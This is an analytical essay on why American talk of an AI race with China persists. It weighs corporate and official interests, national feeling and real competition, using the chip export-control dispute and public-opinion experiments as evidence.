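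Presidents often add to the effect. A president who signs a budget becomes responsible for hundreds of programmes he did not design, and the easiest way to defend them is to repeat the agencies' own arguments. But Friedman lists reasons for a president to play a threat down, such as wanting to cut military spending, end a conflict or move money to a newer danger. The framing is therefore less secure in the White House than in the agencies.

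Careers matter because people notice who gets promoted. Van Evera (2002) argues in *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* that organisations tend to attack the people whose job is to check their ideas. In the 1940s and 1950s the American government purged diplomats who had accurately reported the weakness and corruption of Chiang Kai-shek's government in China. John Paton Davies, one of the best informed, was making furniture in Peru when Washington needed advice on Vietnam. Many of the officials responsible for faulty intelligence, including the mid-1950s estimates of a "bomber gap" with the Soviet Union, were later promoted or reappointed. Van Evera notes exceptions such as George Marshall, who criticised his superiors bluntly and rose anyway, though his colleagues had expected him to be fired.

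An analyst who doubts that China is close behind risks far less today than Davies did. Qian and other specialists say openly that Chinese models lag. The milder danger is that nobody consults them, because an official who has spent years administering chip controls gains little from hearing that the gap is wide.

It is uncertain how far lock-in has gone in AI. The main export controls are only a few years old, and Schmidt's commission closed on schedule. Lock-in may also preserve a policy without preserving the language first used to defend it. Officials could justify the same chip controls by pointing to China's army or its surveillance of its own citizens, without mentioning a race. Someone measuring the durability of the framing would need to count how often people use it, since the survival of an office is weak evidence. Institutions can also preserve other ideas. Friedman notes that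 after the Second World War, laws and traditions in Germany and Japan kept the armed forces small and helped to preserve a reluctance to use force.

### What each explanation expects

The table shows what each explanation predicts if one condition changes and the others stay the same. The scholars cited above did not make these predictions about AI. The predictions are inferred from the explanations, and supporters of an explanation might want to change some of them.

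| Change | Interests | National feeling | Real competition | Mixed account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors stop gaining | Sponsors drop the framing quickly; agencies that still gain keep it | Little change | Little change | Paid promotion stops; use declines slowly while believers and officials carry on |
| Hostility to the rival falls | Little change until the argument stops persuading, then sponsors choose another | Use falls, though concern for national rank may hold some of it up | No change | Use falls first in campaign speeches and last in agencies |
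| The rival falls behind | Sponsors carry on and cite whichever measure shows the smallest gap | Use falls if people cared about rank, less if they disliked the rival | Use falls, but slowly if governments cannot see what the rival is doing | Use continues for years, since few officials gain by announcing the lead |
| A new rival appears | Sponsors name whichever country helps their case | People name the newcomer only if they distrust it or it threatens their rank | People name whichever country is closest, friend or not | Politicians name the newcomer if it is both close and distrusted; existing laws still name the old rival |
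| Speed becomes visibly dangerous | Companies keep the framing until accidents or new rules cost them more than it earns | Use continues, because the danger looks worse in a rival's hands | Use continues if winning would be decisive; otherwise governments look for an agreement | People keep the word "race" but change its goal, for example to building safe AI first |

A new rival would be the most informative change, particularly if it were a friendly country. Suppose a British company built the world's best model and Chinese companies dropped to third place. If Americans chose their rival only by how close its AI was to their own, they would soon speak of a race with Britain. If distrust mattered more, they would keep naming China. Sponsors would probably also keep naming China, since warning Congress about Britain would gain them little. The case would therefore test the explanation from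 real competition well, but it would do little to distinguish distrust from sponsors' interests.

China falling behind is more likely. If the race talk then continued unchanged, defenders of the real-competition explanation could appeal to the security dilemma, so they should say beforehand how long that defence would remain valid.

Visible danger does the least to distinguish the explanations, because each can predict that the race framing will survive it. Warnings about danger can even encourage speed. Anthis and colleagues point out that "superintelligence is coming, so regulate it" is easily shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite Sam Altman, who has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing down, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Friedman's account of agencies also suggests that little would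 change, because officials trained to counter a foreign state would accept a new foreign rival much more readily than the idea that an American laboratory might cause a disaster.

Almost none of the cells include dates. "Quickly" might mean one session of Congress for a lobbyist and ten years for an agency. Without dates, a defender of any explanation can respond to a result that doesn't fit by saying it needs more time.

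### An illustrative model

The mixed account is vaguest about the first change. If sponsors stop gaining, use might slowly decline to nothing or to some lower level that believers maintain by themselves. A small model, made for this reference with invented numbers, illustrates the difference but is not an estimate.

Suppose that use of the framing in any period has two parts. The first is half of the previous period's use, which represents habit and lock-in. The second is new use, which depends on the sponsors' gain and on the audience's receptiveness, each set at 1 to begin with. There are two versions:

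- (a) New use equals gain multiplied by receptiveness. Each needs the other, so a sponsor with an indifferent audience achieves nothing, and neither does a worried audience without a sponsor.
- (b) New use equals half the sum of gain and receptiveness. Each adds something by itself.

When both factors are 1, new use is 1 in either version. Use settles at 2, because half of that carries over and new use adds the other 1. Suppose the sponsors' gain then falls to 0 and stays there.

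| Periods since the fall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in version (a) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Use in version (b) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1 |

In (a) the framing dies out, though not at once. In (b) receptive people keep half of it going indefinitely.

The simplest way to tell the versions apart is to wait and see where use settles, but that can take a long time. Suppose version (a) has very strong lock-in, with 90 percent of use carrying over each period. Four periods after the sponsors lose their gain, use is still at 66 percent of its old level, compared with 53 percent in version (b) with the original carry-over of half. Use in version (a) falls below use in version (b) only in the seventh period. If a period is a year, anyone who judged after four years would wrongly conclude that the framing is more durable in version (a),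 where it will eventually disappear.

Comparing audiences is faster. If a second audience has a receptiveness of only 0.5, raising the sponsors' gain from 0 to 1 in version (a) eventually adds 2 to use in the receptive audience and 1 in the other, while in version (b) it adds 1 in both. Researchers could look for this pattern by measuring people's views of China, waiting some weeks, and then showing a random half of them a company's message about AI and China. Later they would ask everyone to describe AI development in their own words. If the message produced talk of a race mainly among people who already distrusted China, that would favour (a). If it had about the same effect on everyone, that would favour (b). The experiment would cover only ordinary listeners, so it would reveal little about senators or newspaper editors, who produce most of the talk that others hear.

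The years before 2017 offer a rougher test, since most Americans already saw China as a competitor but sponsors were doing much less to promote an AI race. If version (b) is right, the framing should already have been fairly common. CSET's counts don't show whether it was, because they include rivalry between companies.

### Why persistence cannot separate interests from feeling

If people still speak of a race years after the sponsors have stopped gaining, that does not show that national feeling was behind it. Gain and receptiveness enter both versions of the model in exactly the same way, so use of the framing follows the same path whether the sponsors lose their gain or the audience loses its receptiveness. A settled level of 1 in version (b) could mean that worried citizens are still using the framing without sponsors, or that sponsors are repeating it to people who have stopped caring,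 and counting newspaper articles will not distinguish the two cases.

Observers may also wrongly conclude that the sponsors have stopped gaining. Van Evera writes in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare that propaganda is "self-concealing" and so hard to study. A company that has won its fight over safety rules might keep mentioning China because of a contract the public doesn't know about.

Blowback causes a deeper problem because it turns one explanation into the other. If sponsors spent ten years teaching people to fear a Chinese lead, that fear is now real and will show up in surveys. Interests would then explain where the framing came from, and feeling would explain why it lasts. In the model, receptiveness would partly depend on how much the sponsors gained in the past, which neither version allows for.

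Researchers therefore need dated evidence on interests and national feeling, as well as on when speakers used the race description. They would have to record what each sponsor stood to gain and how an audience felt about China before a change, then follow both speakers who lost their stake and speakers who never had one. A law or court ruling that suddenly removed one company's reason to mention China would be ideal, because public feeling would be unlikely to shift in the same week.

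## Whether the framing changes with the interests of those who use it

The dispute over exporting AI chips is a good test of whether interests drive the race framing, because the companies involved want opposite policies. If interests do drive it, speakers should agree that America must beat China but argue for whichever policy benefits them most. Chip makers should conclude that America wins by selling chips, and companies that compete with Chinese AI models should conclude that it wins by withholding chips. The explanation would be doubtful if many speakers used the framing to argue for policies that hurt them, or if companies that stood to gain from the framing didn't use it.

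### Winning by withholding chips and winning by selling them

The government was the first to argue for withholding chips. In a September 2022 speech to Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had long been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors but now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The main export controls followed a month later. The prepared text, Sullivan (2022), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, does not contain the word "race". Sullivan named China only in passing and discussed AI alongside biotechnology and clean energy.

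In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration extended its chip export controls to most of the world. Under its "diffusion rule", close allies faced few restrictions, most other countries could buy a limited number of advanced chips, and adversaries faced strict controls. Nvidia objected immediately. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, wrote that the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would only weaken the country. America, he wrote, "wins through innovation, competition and by sharing our technologies with the world". Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than at home, and that 17 percent of its revenue came from China.

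Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted a stricter rule. Countries in the middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without permission. In *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), published that April, Anthropic asked for a lower limit, because smugglers could keep placing orders just below it, and for more enforcement funding. A month earlier it had urged the Trump administration to close what it called a "loophole" for the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

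Both companies appealed to Donald Trump's first term. Finkle praised it for letting American industry "compete and win on merit", and Anthropic praised it for having "correctly diagnosed" that AI would be central to competition with China. Trump was about to decide the matter, so each company had good reason to present its own preference as his.

Trump's Commerce Department scrapped the diffusion rule. It also blocked sales of the H20 to China, but reversed itself after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied the president, according to Phenomenal World. Huang argued that China should depend on American-designed chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200, according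 to CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*. Sullivan told The New York Times, "This decision is nuts" (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Both sides of the debate over export controls even used the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence. Anthropic argued that DeepSeek proved the controls were working, since the company had relied on chips obtained before they took effect and had openly said it did not have enough. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought DeepSeek had shown that Chinese models were months behind rather than years. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reports that he blamed strict export rules for driving other countries towards Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

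Supporters and opponents of chip sales to China disagree about whether American chips would help Chinese laboratories catch up and whether selling them would weaken Huawei, both of which are partly matters of fact. The evidence on Huawei is awkward for supporters. Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips in September 2025, and by mid-May 2026 Chinese companies had not bought a single H200, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. It is hard to make Chinese developers dependent on chips their government does not want them to have. Supporters can reply, as ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues, that Washington's restrictions had already given Beijing the protected market it wanted for its own chip makers. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that China's drive for self-sufficiency long predates the controls,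 so lifting them was unlikely to end it.

An honest person could hold either view. Nvidia and Anthropic each believed the version of the facts that suited its business, as the interest-based explanation predicts.

The disagreement is also narrower than the language suggests. On 15 July 2025 Sacks said that the United States should not sell China its best chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip maker AMD, said the same of her company's most advanced products. Anthropic wants the government to promote exports of American AI to friendly countries. They mainly disagree about selling older chips to China and about how many advanced chips to allow in countries that are neither close allies nor adversaries.

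Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* describes how speakers at a Washington conference in September 2025 used the race to support different positions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology. Senator Ted Cruz said beating China had to come before regulating AI safety. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for governing AI, warned that America would fall behind if people did not trust its safety rules. The article calls the race "an all-purpose card" that could support almost any position. In these four cases, it supported what the speaker sold or, in Cruz's case, a bill he had introduced the week before.

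### From AGI to market share

Government policy changed, as corporate lobbying did. Biden's officials increasingly spoke of a race to AGI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* that the administration was "building a foundation for something that was coming" and would arrive after they left office. Transformer reports that after the release of ChatGPT, the officials came to believe AGI was near and accepted the core of the dominance doctrine, under which denying chips to China is a sensible policy.

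The prospect of AGI is a weaker explanation for how the controls began. The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes a planning exercise that Sullivan ran in 2022 on the possible results of an AI arms race with China. AGI was one of many, along with trade wars and real wars. His speech that September was about chips as the basis of military and economic strength. The prospect of AGI seems to have given officials a more urgent reason for a policy they had already chosen.

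Under Trump, winning the race came to mean selling American technology. The administration launched its AI Action Plan in July 2025 at a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race", hosted by *All-In*, the show Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill and Valley Forum (Fortune, 2025). Two months later Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, defined the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring that share by the amount of text that models process, but this is hard to count, especially in China. Sacks said that an American share of, say, 80 percent in five years would mean victory.

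The two administrations drew their staff from different places. Several people behind Biden's controls, including Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, had overlapped at CSET or at the White House science office. Matheny had earlier studied risks to human survival at Oxford. Among Trump's advisers, Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and Elon Musk's company xAI, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

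This does not prove that Biden's policy came only from conviction or Trump's only from money. Sacks's investments explain his dislike of regulation better than his views on selling chips to China, because none of the companies he invested in depends on such sales. There is a looser connection through lobbying, since Microsoft and Oracle joined Nvidia in opposing the diffusion rule, and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tighter controls. On the other side, Coefficient Giving, which funded CSET, has close links to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

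Beliefs about timing could also explain the change. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that technologies such as electricity took decades to change economies and armies. If AI is similar, the damage from export controls, such as pushing China to build its own chip industry, has time to outweigh the benefits. Someone who expects AGI in two years will care much less about that damage. Krishnan, who calls imminent AGI a distraction, wants to sell chips to China. Amodei expects AGI soon and wants to withhold them. Their beliefs about timing predict their policies about as well as their careers do.

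Beliefs and careers are hard to separate here, because people who expect AGI soon often work at companies trying to build it. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says he already thought computing power was central to AI and national security when he arrived at the White House in 2021. He said this in late 2025, after events had made the belief look wise, but his earlier work at CSET makes the claim credible. There is little sign that officials changed their minds in 2025. Voters replaced one group with another that already disagreed with it, and each group inherited the race framing and changed its goal.

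### Speakers whose stake changed

A person who keeps the same job while his interests change is better evidence than two people with different interests. The best-known candidate is Mark Zuckerberg, who was courting Beijing when he jogged in Tiananmen Square in 2016. In April 2018, senators called him to testify about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He now had a strong reason to discourage new privacy laws, and he told the senators that Chinese internet companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat". He also said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind "Chinese competitors" who faced different rules.

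Zuckerberg still hoped to do business in China when he warned Congress about Chinese companies in April 2018, so the reversal was less clear-cut than these two dates suggest. That July, Facebook registered a subsidiary in Hangzhou, but newspapers reported that the authorities withdrew their approval within days. The timing suggests that the threat of regulation at home prompted the warning more than disappointment in China did. In a speech at Georgetown University in October 2019, Zuckerberg said that Facebook had never agreed terms with Beijing and now had more freedom to speak out.

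But American politics had also changed between Zuckerberg's jog and his testimony. China had published its AI plan, and Trump's first national security strategy had described China's economic rise as a threat. An executive with no stake in China might also have become more critical in those two years. Zuckerberg's case is good evidence that interests affect when someone speaks and how loudly, but weaker evidence that interests created the belief, because we don't know what he privately thought of Chinese competition in 2016.

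Nvidia's stake is now changing as well. On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. That share cannot be compared directly with the earlier 17 percent, which covered all of Nvidia's products. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* calls this a notable shift for a company that had spent years fighting for the right to sell more.

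Kress gave no reason, and too much happened at once to isolate one. Huang had left the company the week before, after reports of several affairs, including one with a woman whom the US government is investigating for possibly aiding Chinese intelligence. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him. The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in other countries, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. The sum involved was small, so retreating cost little.

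The next year or two should help show whether Nvidia's framing follows its interests. If it does, and the company no longer expects much revenue from China, its executives will stop arguing that America wins by selling chips there, but will keep making that argument about the Middle East and Southeast Asia, where they have sales to protect. If they keep arguing for sales to China with nothing to gain, they probably believed the argument.

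### Two readings of Anthropic

Anthropic's position has attracted the most argument about motive, because critics accuse it both of greed and of something close to religious faith.

Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, accuses Anthropic of greed in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*. He criticizes the company's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that contrasts a future in which democracies lead AI by one to two years with one in which China has nearly caught up. The paper ranks the raw intelligence of models above their adoption at home, their spread abroad and political stability. Leamer objects that raw intelligence is where Anthropic is strongest, since it sells expensive, closed models. He thinks most businesses would settle for a cheaper model that is good enough, and that Chinese companies offer one.

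Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies it recommends. Chinese laboratories with fewer chips would train weaker models and have less capacity to serve customers, and Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, has no chip sales to lose. Anthropic also wants the government to act against distillation, and its own models are among those being copied.

Leamer accuses Anthropic, a competitor, of exploiting the premise of a race, but he relies on that premise himself. He accepts tighter enforcement against smuggling, closing loopholes in the export controls and defending American models from distillation, which are most of Anthropic's requests about China. He opposes the domestic safety rules Anthropic supports, on the ground that America must win the race.

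In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding accuses the company of treating its view of China as an article of faith, and lists seven assumptions that he considers unfounded. For example, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. By May 2026 the date had become 2028, but the recommendation to tighten controls had not changed. To Ding this looks like believers rescheduling the end of the world. A lobbyist with a fixed goal could equally behave this way, and Ding does not entirely rule that out. He writes that Anthropic uses a sense of emergency for its own purposes, and notes that many potential critics, including former Biden officials, now work there or hope to.

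Some of the evidence favours conviction over commercial interest as the explanation. Anthropic supports talks on safety with Chinese experts, which bring it no obvious commercial benefit. It has also qualified the very useful slogan of a "race", writing in a paper in May that the word gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", although the same paper refers to "a race for compute". It disagrees on export controls with the trade group that represents Amazon, one of its largest investors. Amodei had already proposed in 2024 that democracies scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips.

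None of this rules out the commercial reading, because Anthropic's leaders would have reason to support the same chip policy whether they were motivated by belief or by commercial advantage. Only a policy on which the two motives conflict could show which one matters more. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down is a partial example, since a slowdown would also restrain Anthropic, but it could protect companies that are already ahead. On the present evidence, Anthropic's leaders most likely believe what they say about China, but they have had little occasion to find out whether they would still say it if it seriously harmed the company.

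### Speaking at a cost, or staying silent

Some people use the framing against their own interests. By the time Trump approved exports of the H200 to China, senators of both parties had introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would ban exports of such chips there for 30 months, according to Quartz. The Republicans among them were opposing a president of their own party and the world's leading AI chip maker. Earlier that year, security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 "endangers the United States' economic and military edge" in AI. Anyone in that group who hoped for another appointment was taking a risk. Voters may reward a senator for being tough on China, so it is uncertain how much the senators risked, but self-interest does not explain any sponsor's position very well.

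Sullivan is a weaker case. He kept defending the controls after he lost the authority they gave him, but a former official also wants his main policy to be remembered well.

Researchers without a product to sell disagree with one another. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported using control over computing power to steer AI towards America and its allies. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued for selling the H200 chip. Ding rejects much of the urgency behind both the controls and the race. Donors may influence think tanks, but it is hard to explain all three positions by funding.

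A company's silence about China is harder to interpret. Google, as noted earlier, did not name China when it asked for much the same relief from state rules as OpenAI did in March 2025. Cui (2025), in *Between Two Worlds*, reviews research on American multinationals in China and reports that since the trade war of 2018 they have commonly stayed in the country and resisted Washington's policy discreetly rather than publicly. A company with Chinese customers, suppliers or factories has good reason not to call China a rival in public, so its silence would be self-interested too. But counting both speech and silence as evidence that interests shape the framing is open to Woolgar's objection, unless someone first records how much business each company has in China.

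The table compares what each speaker argued with what one would expect given the speaker's stake. These expectations are inferences, and other people might draw some of them differently.

| Speaker | Stake | Position the stake predicts | Position taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | Sales in China and other foreign markets | Fewer controls | Fewer controls |
| AMD, 2025 | The same | Fewer controls | Control the newest chips, sell American technology widely |
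| Anthropic, 2025–26 | Cheaper Chinese rivals | Tighter controls | Tighter controls |
| Google, 2025 | Relief from state rules | Cite a race with China | Cited global competition, named no rival |
| Sullivan, 2025 | The reputation of his policy | Keep the controls | Keep the controls |
| Republican sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act, 2025 | Good relations with Trump | Leave chip sales to him | Ban the sales |

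Interests explain the framing well for the companies that make or depend on advanced chips, and noticeably less well for Google and the senators. These are the most outspoken participants in the dispute, and lobbyists are more likely to be outspoken when their companies have a lot at stake. A random sample of people who talk about the race would therefore probably show a weaker connection between interests and framing.

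### The premise everyone shares

Interests cannot explain the premise in the same way, because speakers with opposite stakes accept it. Nvidia, which wanted Chinese customers, had the strongest reason to reject it. Yet its executives argued that selling to China was how to beat China, when they might have argued that China was an ordinary market or that trade would make both countries richer. When Huang departed from the consensus and called China hawks "unpatriotic", he was widely condemned. In March 2025 no major technology company publicly proposed giving China the leading American chips.

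Someone who explains the framing by interests can reply that every speaker gains by sounding persuasive in Washington, and that speakers adopt the premise simply to be heard. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told *Transformer* of an "open secret" that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. This reply is probably right, but Nvidia adopted the premise because senators and officials already believed it, so Nvidia's interest cannot explain their belief. They might have believed it because of national feeling, because China really was close behind, or because earlier sponsors had spent years persuading them.

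Officials can also share the premise of a race while disagreeing about how close it is. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Burgum's department oversees much of the land and fuel that new power plants need, so the urgency may have suited its interests. But Bessent, who described a comfortable lead, also spoke of the need to keep it.

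A comparison with other countries could help locate the source of the premise. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, and the South Korean chip maker Samsung also stand to lose Chinese business under American controls. If their executives lobby at home for the freedom to sell without promising to beat China, the premise comes from American politics rather than from having chips or machines to sell.

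## Whether the public responds to talk of a race with China

American politicians and executives may take the premise of a race for granted because the public does. If so, news of Chinese progress should make people want more spending or fewer rules, those who distrust China most should respond most, and voters who have to choose should put staying ahead of China above other goals. Researchers have tested parts of this in surveys and experiments since 2018. The results support the explanation from national feeling less than polls about American leadership would suggest, but hardly any of the studies tested the race framing by itself.

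### An experiment from 2018

The closest test is also one of the oldest. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describe an experiment on 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of the participants read nothing else. The rest also read one of three messages, which the *Topline questionnaire* prints in full:

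- **Nationalist.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more, and to work with American companies, so that the country stays ahead of China. A leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official compares China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risks.** The two countries may rush to deploy military systems that they cannot understand or control, which could cause a catastrophic accident. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a third world war.
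- **Common humanity.** This message repeats the warning about accidents but quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that, with good management, it could serve the whole world.

Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The figures are percentages of each group, and the remaining participants were neutral or did not know.

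| Message | People | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 510 | 49 | 14 | 49 | 16 |
| Nationalist | 505 | 48 | 17 | 46 | 19 |
| War risks | 493 | 46 | 20 | 50 | 16 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 50 | 13 | 51 | 15 |

The nationalist message did not increase support for military AI. Slightly fewer people agreed with investing after reading it, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

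Zhang and Dafoe report that only the war-risks message had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more investment by 27 percent. The share who agreed fell by only three percentage points, so the 27 percent probably refers to the average rating on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). That average fell from 0.62 to 0.43, calculated from the published percentages without the "don't know" answers. Some people moved from strong agreement to mild agreement, and others from neutral to opposed.

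Even this effect is doubtful. The Hawking message contained the same warning about accidents and changed nothing, so the result depends on Musk's words about a world war, the hopeful ending of the Hawking message, or chance. Zhang and Dafoe compared three messages on two statements. Even if none of the messages had any effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would look significant about a quarter of the time.

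The bigger limitation is in the test of the nationalist message. All participants had already read that an arms race with China was beginning, so the experiment measured only the effect of additional race talk. The first paragraph may already have had all the effect that such talk can have, or it may have had none. The memo was also attributed to an unnamed official with no party, and the theory of elite cues predicts that such a source would have little influence.

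The participants also did not regard the two policies as opposites. The correlation between agreeing to invest and agreeing to cooperate is −0.05 in *Additional data analysis results*, so a person who wanted to keep up with China was about as likely as anyone else to want to work with it. When Zhang and Dafoe asked how important it was to manage each of thirteen AI problems, preventing a US-China arms race averaged 2.52 on a scale from 0 to 3, the same as making AI accurate in diagnosing disease and a little below protecting privacy.

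Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Since 2018 Americans have lived through a pandemic that many blamed on China, started using chatbots, and heard two presidents describe Chinese AI as a danger. The same messages might now work better, or they might work less well because people have already heard similar ones.

### Weapons that an adversary is already building

A Brookings survey from August 2018 seems to show the opposite. It asked 2,000 American internet users whether "AI technologies" should "be developed for warfare". Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no and 32 percent were unsure. When the question added "if we know adversaries already are developing them", 45 percent said yes and 25 percent said no. The unsure share barely changed, so the net gain in support came from opponents. With the added wording, support was higher among men (51 percent) than women (39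 percent), and people of retirement age were the most supportive age group.

Gallup later asked a similar question for Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 percent supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. If other nations developed them first, 53 percent would support it and 32 percent would oppose it.

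The effect is large and apparently stable, at 15 points in one survey and 14 in the other. But neither question named China, and both presented the rival's weapons as a fact. Someone with no feelings about China could reasonably want to match a possible enemy's weapons, so the answers fit the security dilemma at least as well as national feeling. If dislike of China were behind them, the effect should have grown as American opinion of China worsened after 2018. It did not, though the questions differ enough that this comparison is only suggestive. Brookings also asked its two questions one after the other, so people could see what had changed and may have felt that it should affect their answer.

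Support for military AI did not rise along with hostility to China. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) reports that opposition to military uses grew slightly between a 2018 survey of 1,000 American adults and a 2020 survey of another 1,000, which used the same questions. The surveys included no questions about China, but American opinion of China was worsening in those years, so a public that connected the two subjects should have become more supportive of military AI.

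### Reminders and labels in China

The best evidence that talk of rivalry can influence people comes from China. In an online experiment, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded some Chinese internet users of the competition with the United States over AI and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, and more likely to think data are a key input for Chinese companies competing in AI. The increase was larger among men and people with a college education.

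Lee and colleagues infer from who responded that nationalism is the likely cause. But educated men might also be the people who follow technology news and quickly see why an AI company needs data, in which case the reminder worked partly by informing them. Either way, participants became more willing to give up something of their own, whereas Zhang and Dafoe's participants only had to approve of government spending. A reminder may be more effective in the country under sanctions than in the one imposing them.

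If Lee and colleagues are right about nationalism, the result also resembles the version of the illustrative model in which sponsors and receptive audiences need each other, because the same reminder had more effect where national feeling was presumably stronger. The resemblance is loose, since the experiment measured what people would do with their data, not whether they began to describe AI as a race.

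*One Schema, Two Verdicts?*, a paper presented at a seminar in Hong Kong in July 2026, examines how national feeling affects people's views of particular products. Its cases are a domestic hardware company under sanctions, a well-known foreign AI system and a celebrated domestic one, so the country is almost certainly China. In the first of three studies, the researchers analysed social media discussions and found that people returned to stories of victimhood from the sanctions episode when discussing the foreign AI, but told stories of breakthroughs and pride about the domestic one. In the second, a survey experiment, messages about a technological threat significantly lowered positive feelings toward the foreign system. In the third, participants judged the same model, which the researchers attributed to the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community.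 The researchers conclude that people judge AI partly by the country it represents.

They treat national feeling about technology as a response to particular situations rather than a fixed attitude. That would support the reply that events explain when the framing appears, but it would also mean the feeling can subside between episodes. Dong, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT, A New Battlefield of Techno-Nationalism in China*, similarly found that people who saw ChatGPT as a contest among nations reacted to it more emotionally than its abilities alone would explain.

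An American experiment suggests that such feelings may not be very strong. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), 403 adults from a nationally representative sample debated a chatbot for three rounds. Researchers introduced it as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", but both were the same OpenAI model, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion. Participants changed their minds substantially, and by about as much with either label. Before the debate, they had less trust in the Chinese chatbot as a social partner, but not in its ability to do the job. Participants high in collective narcissism, a belief that one's own group is exceptional and deserves more recognition, changed their minds less with both chatbots.

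The Chinese and American studies measured different things. People can say they dislike a rival's AI and still take its arguments seriously, much as Americans who worry about China download Chinese apps. A politician can probably persuade an audience to distrust Chinese AI easily, but that distrust may not change much else.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

If distrust of China makes people want to compete with it, those who distrust it should also be more supportive of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this with a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.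 They also answered questions about AI in general, the use of force, and whether they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly.

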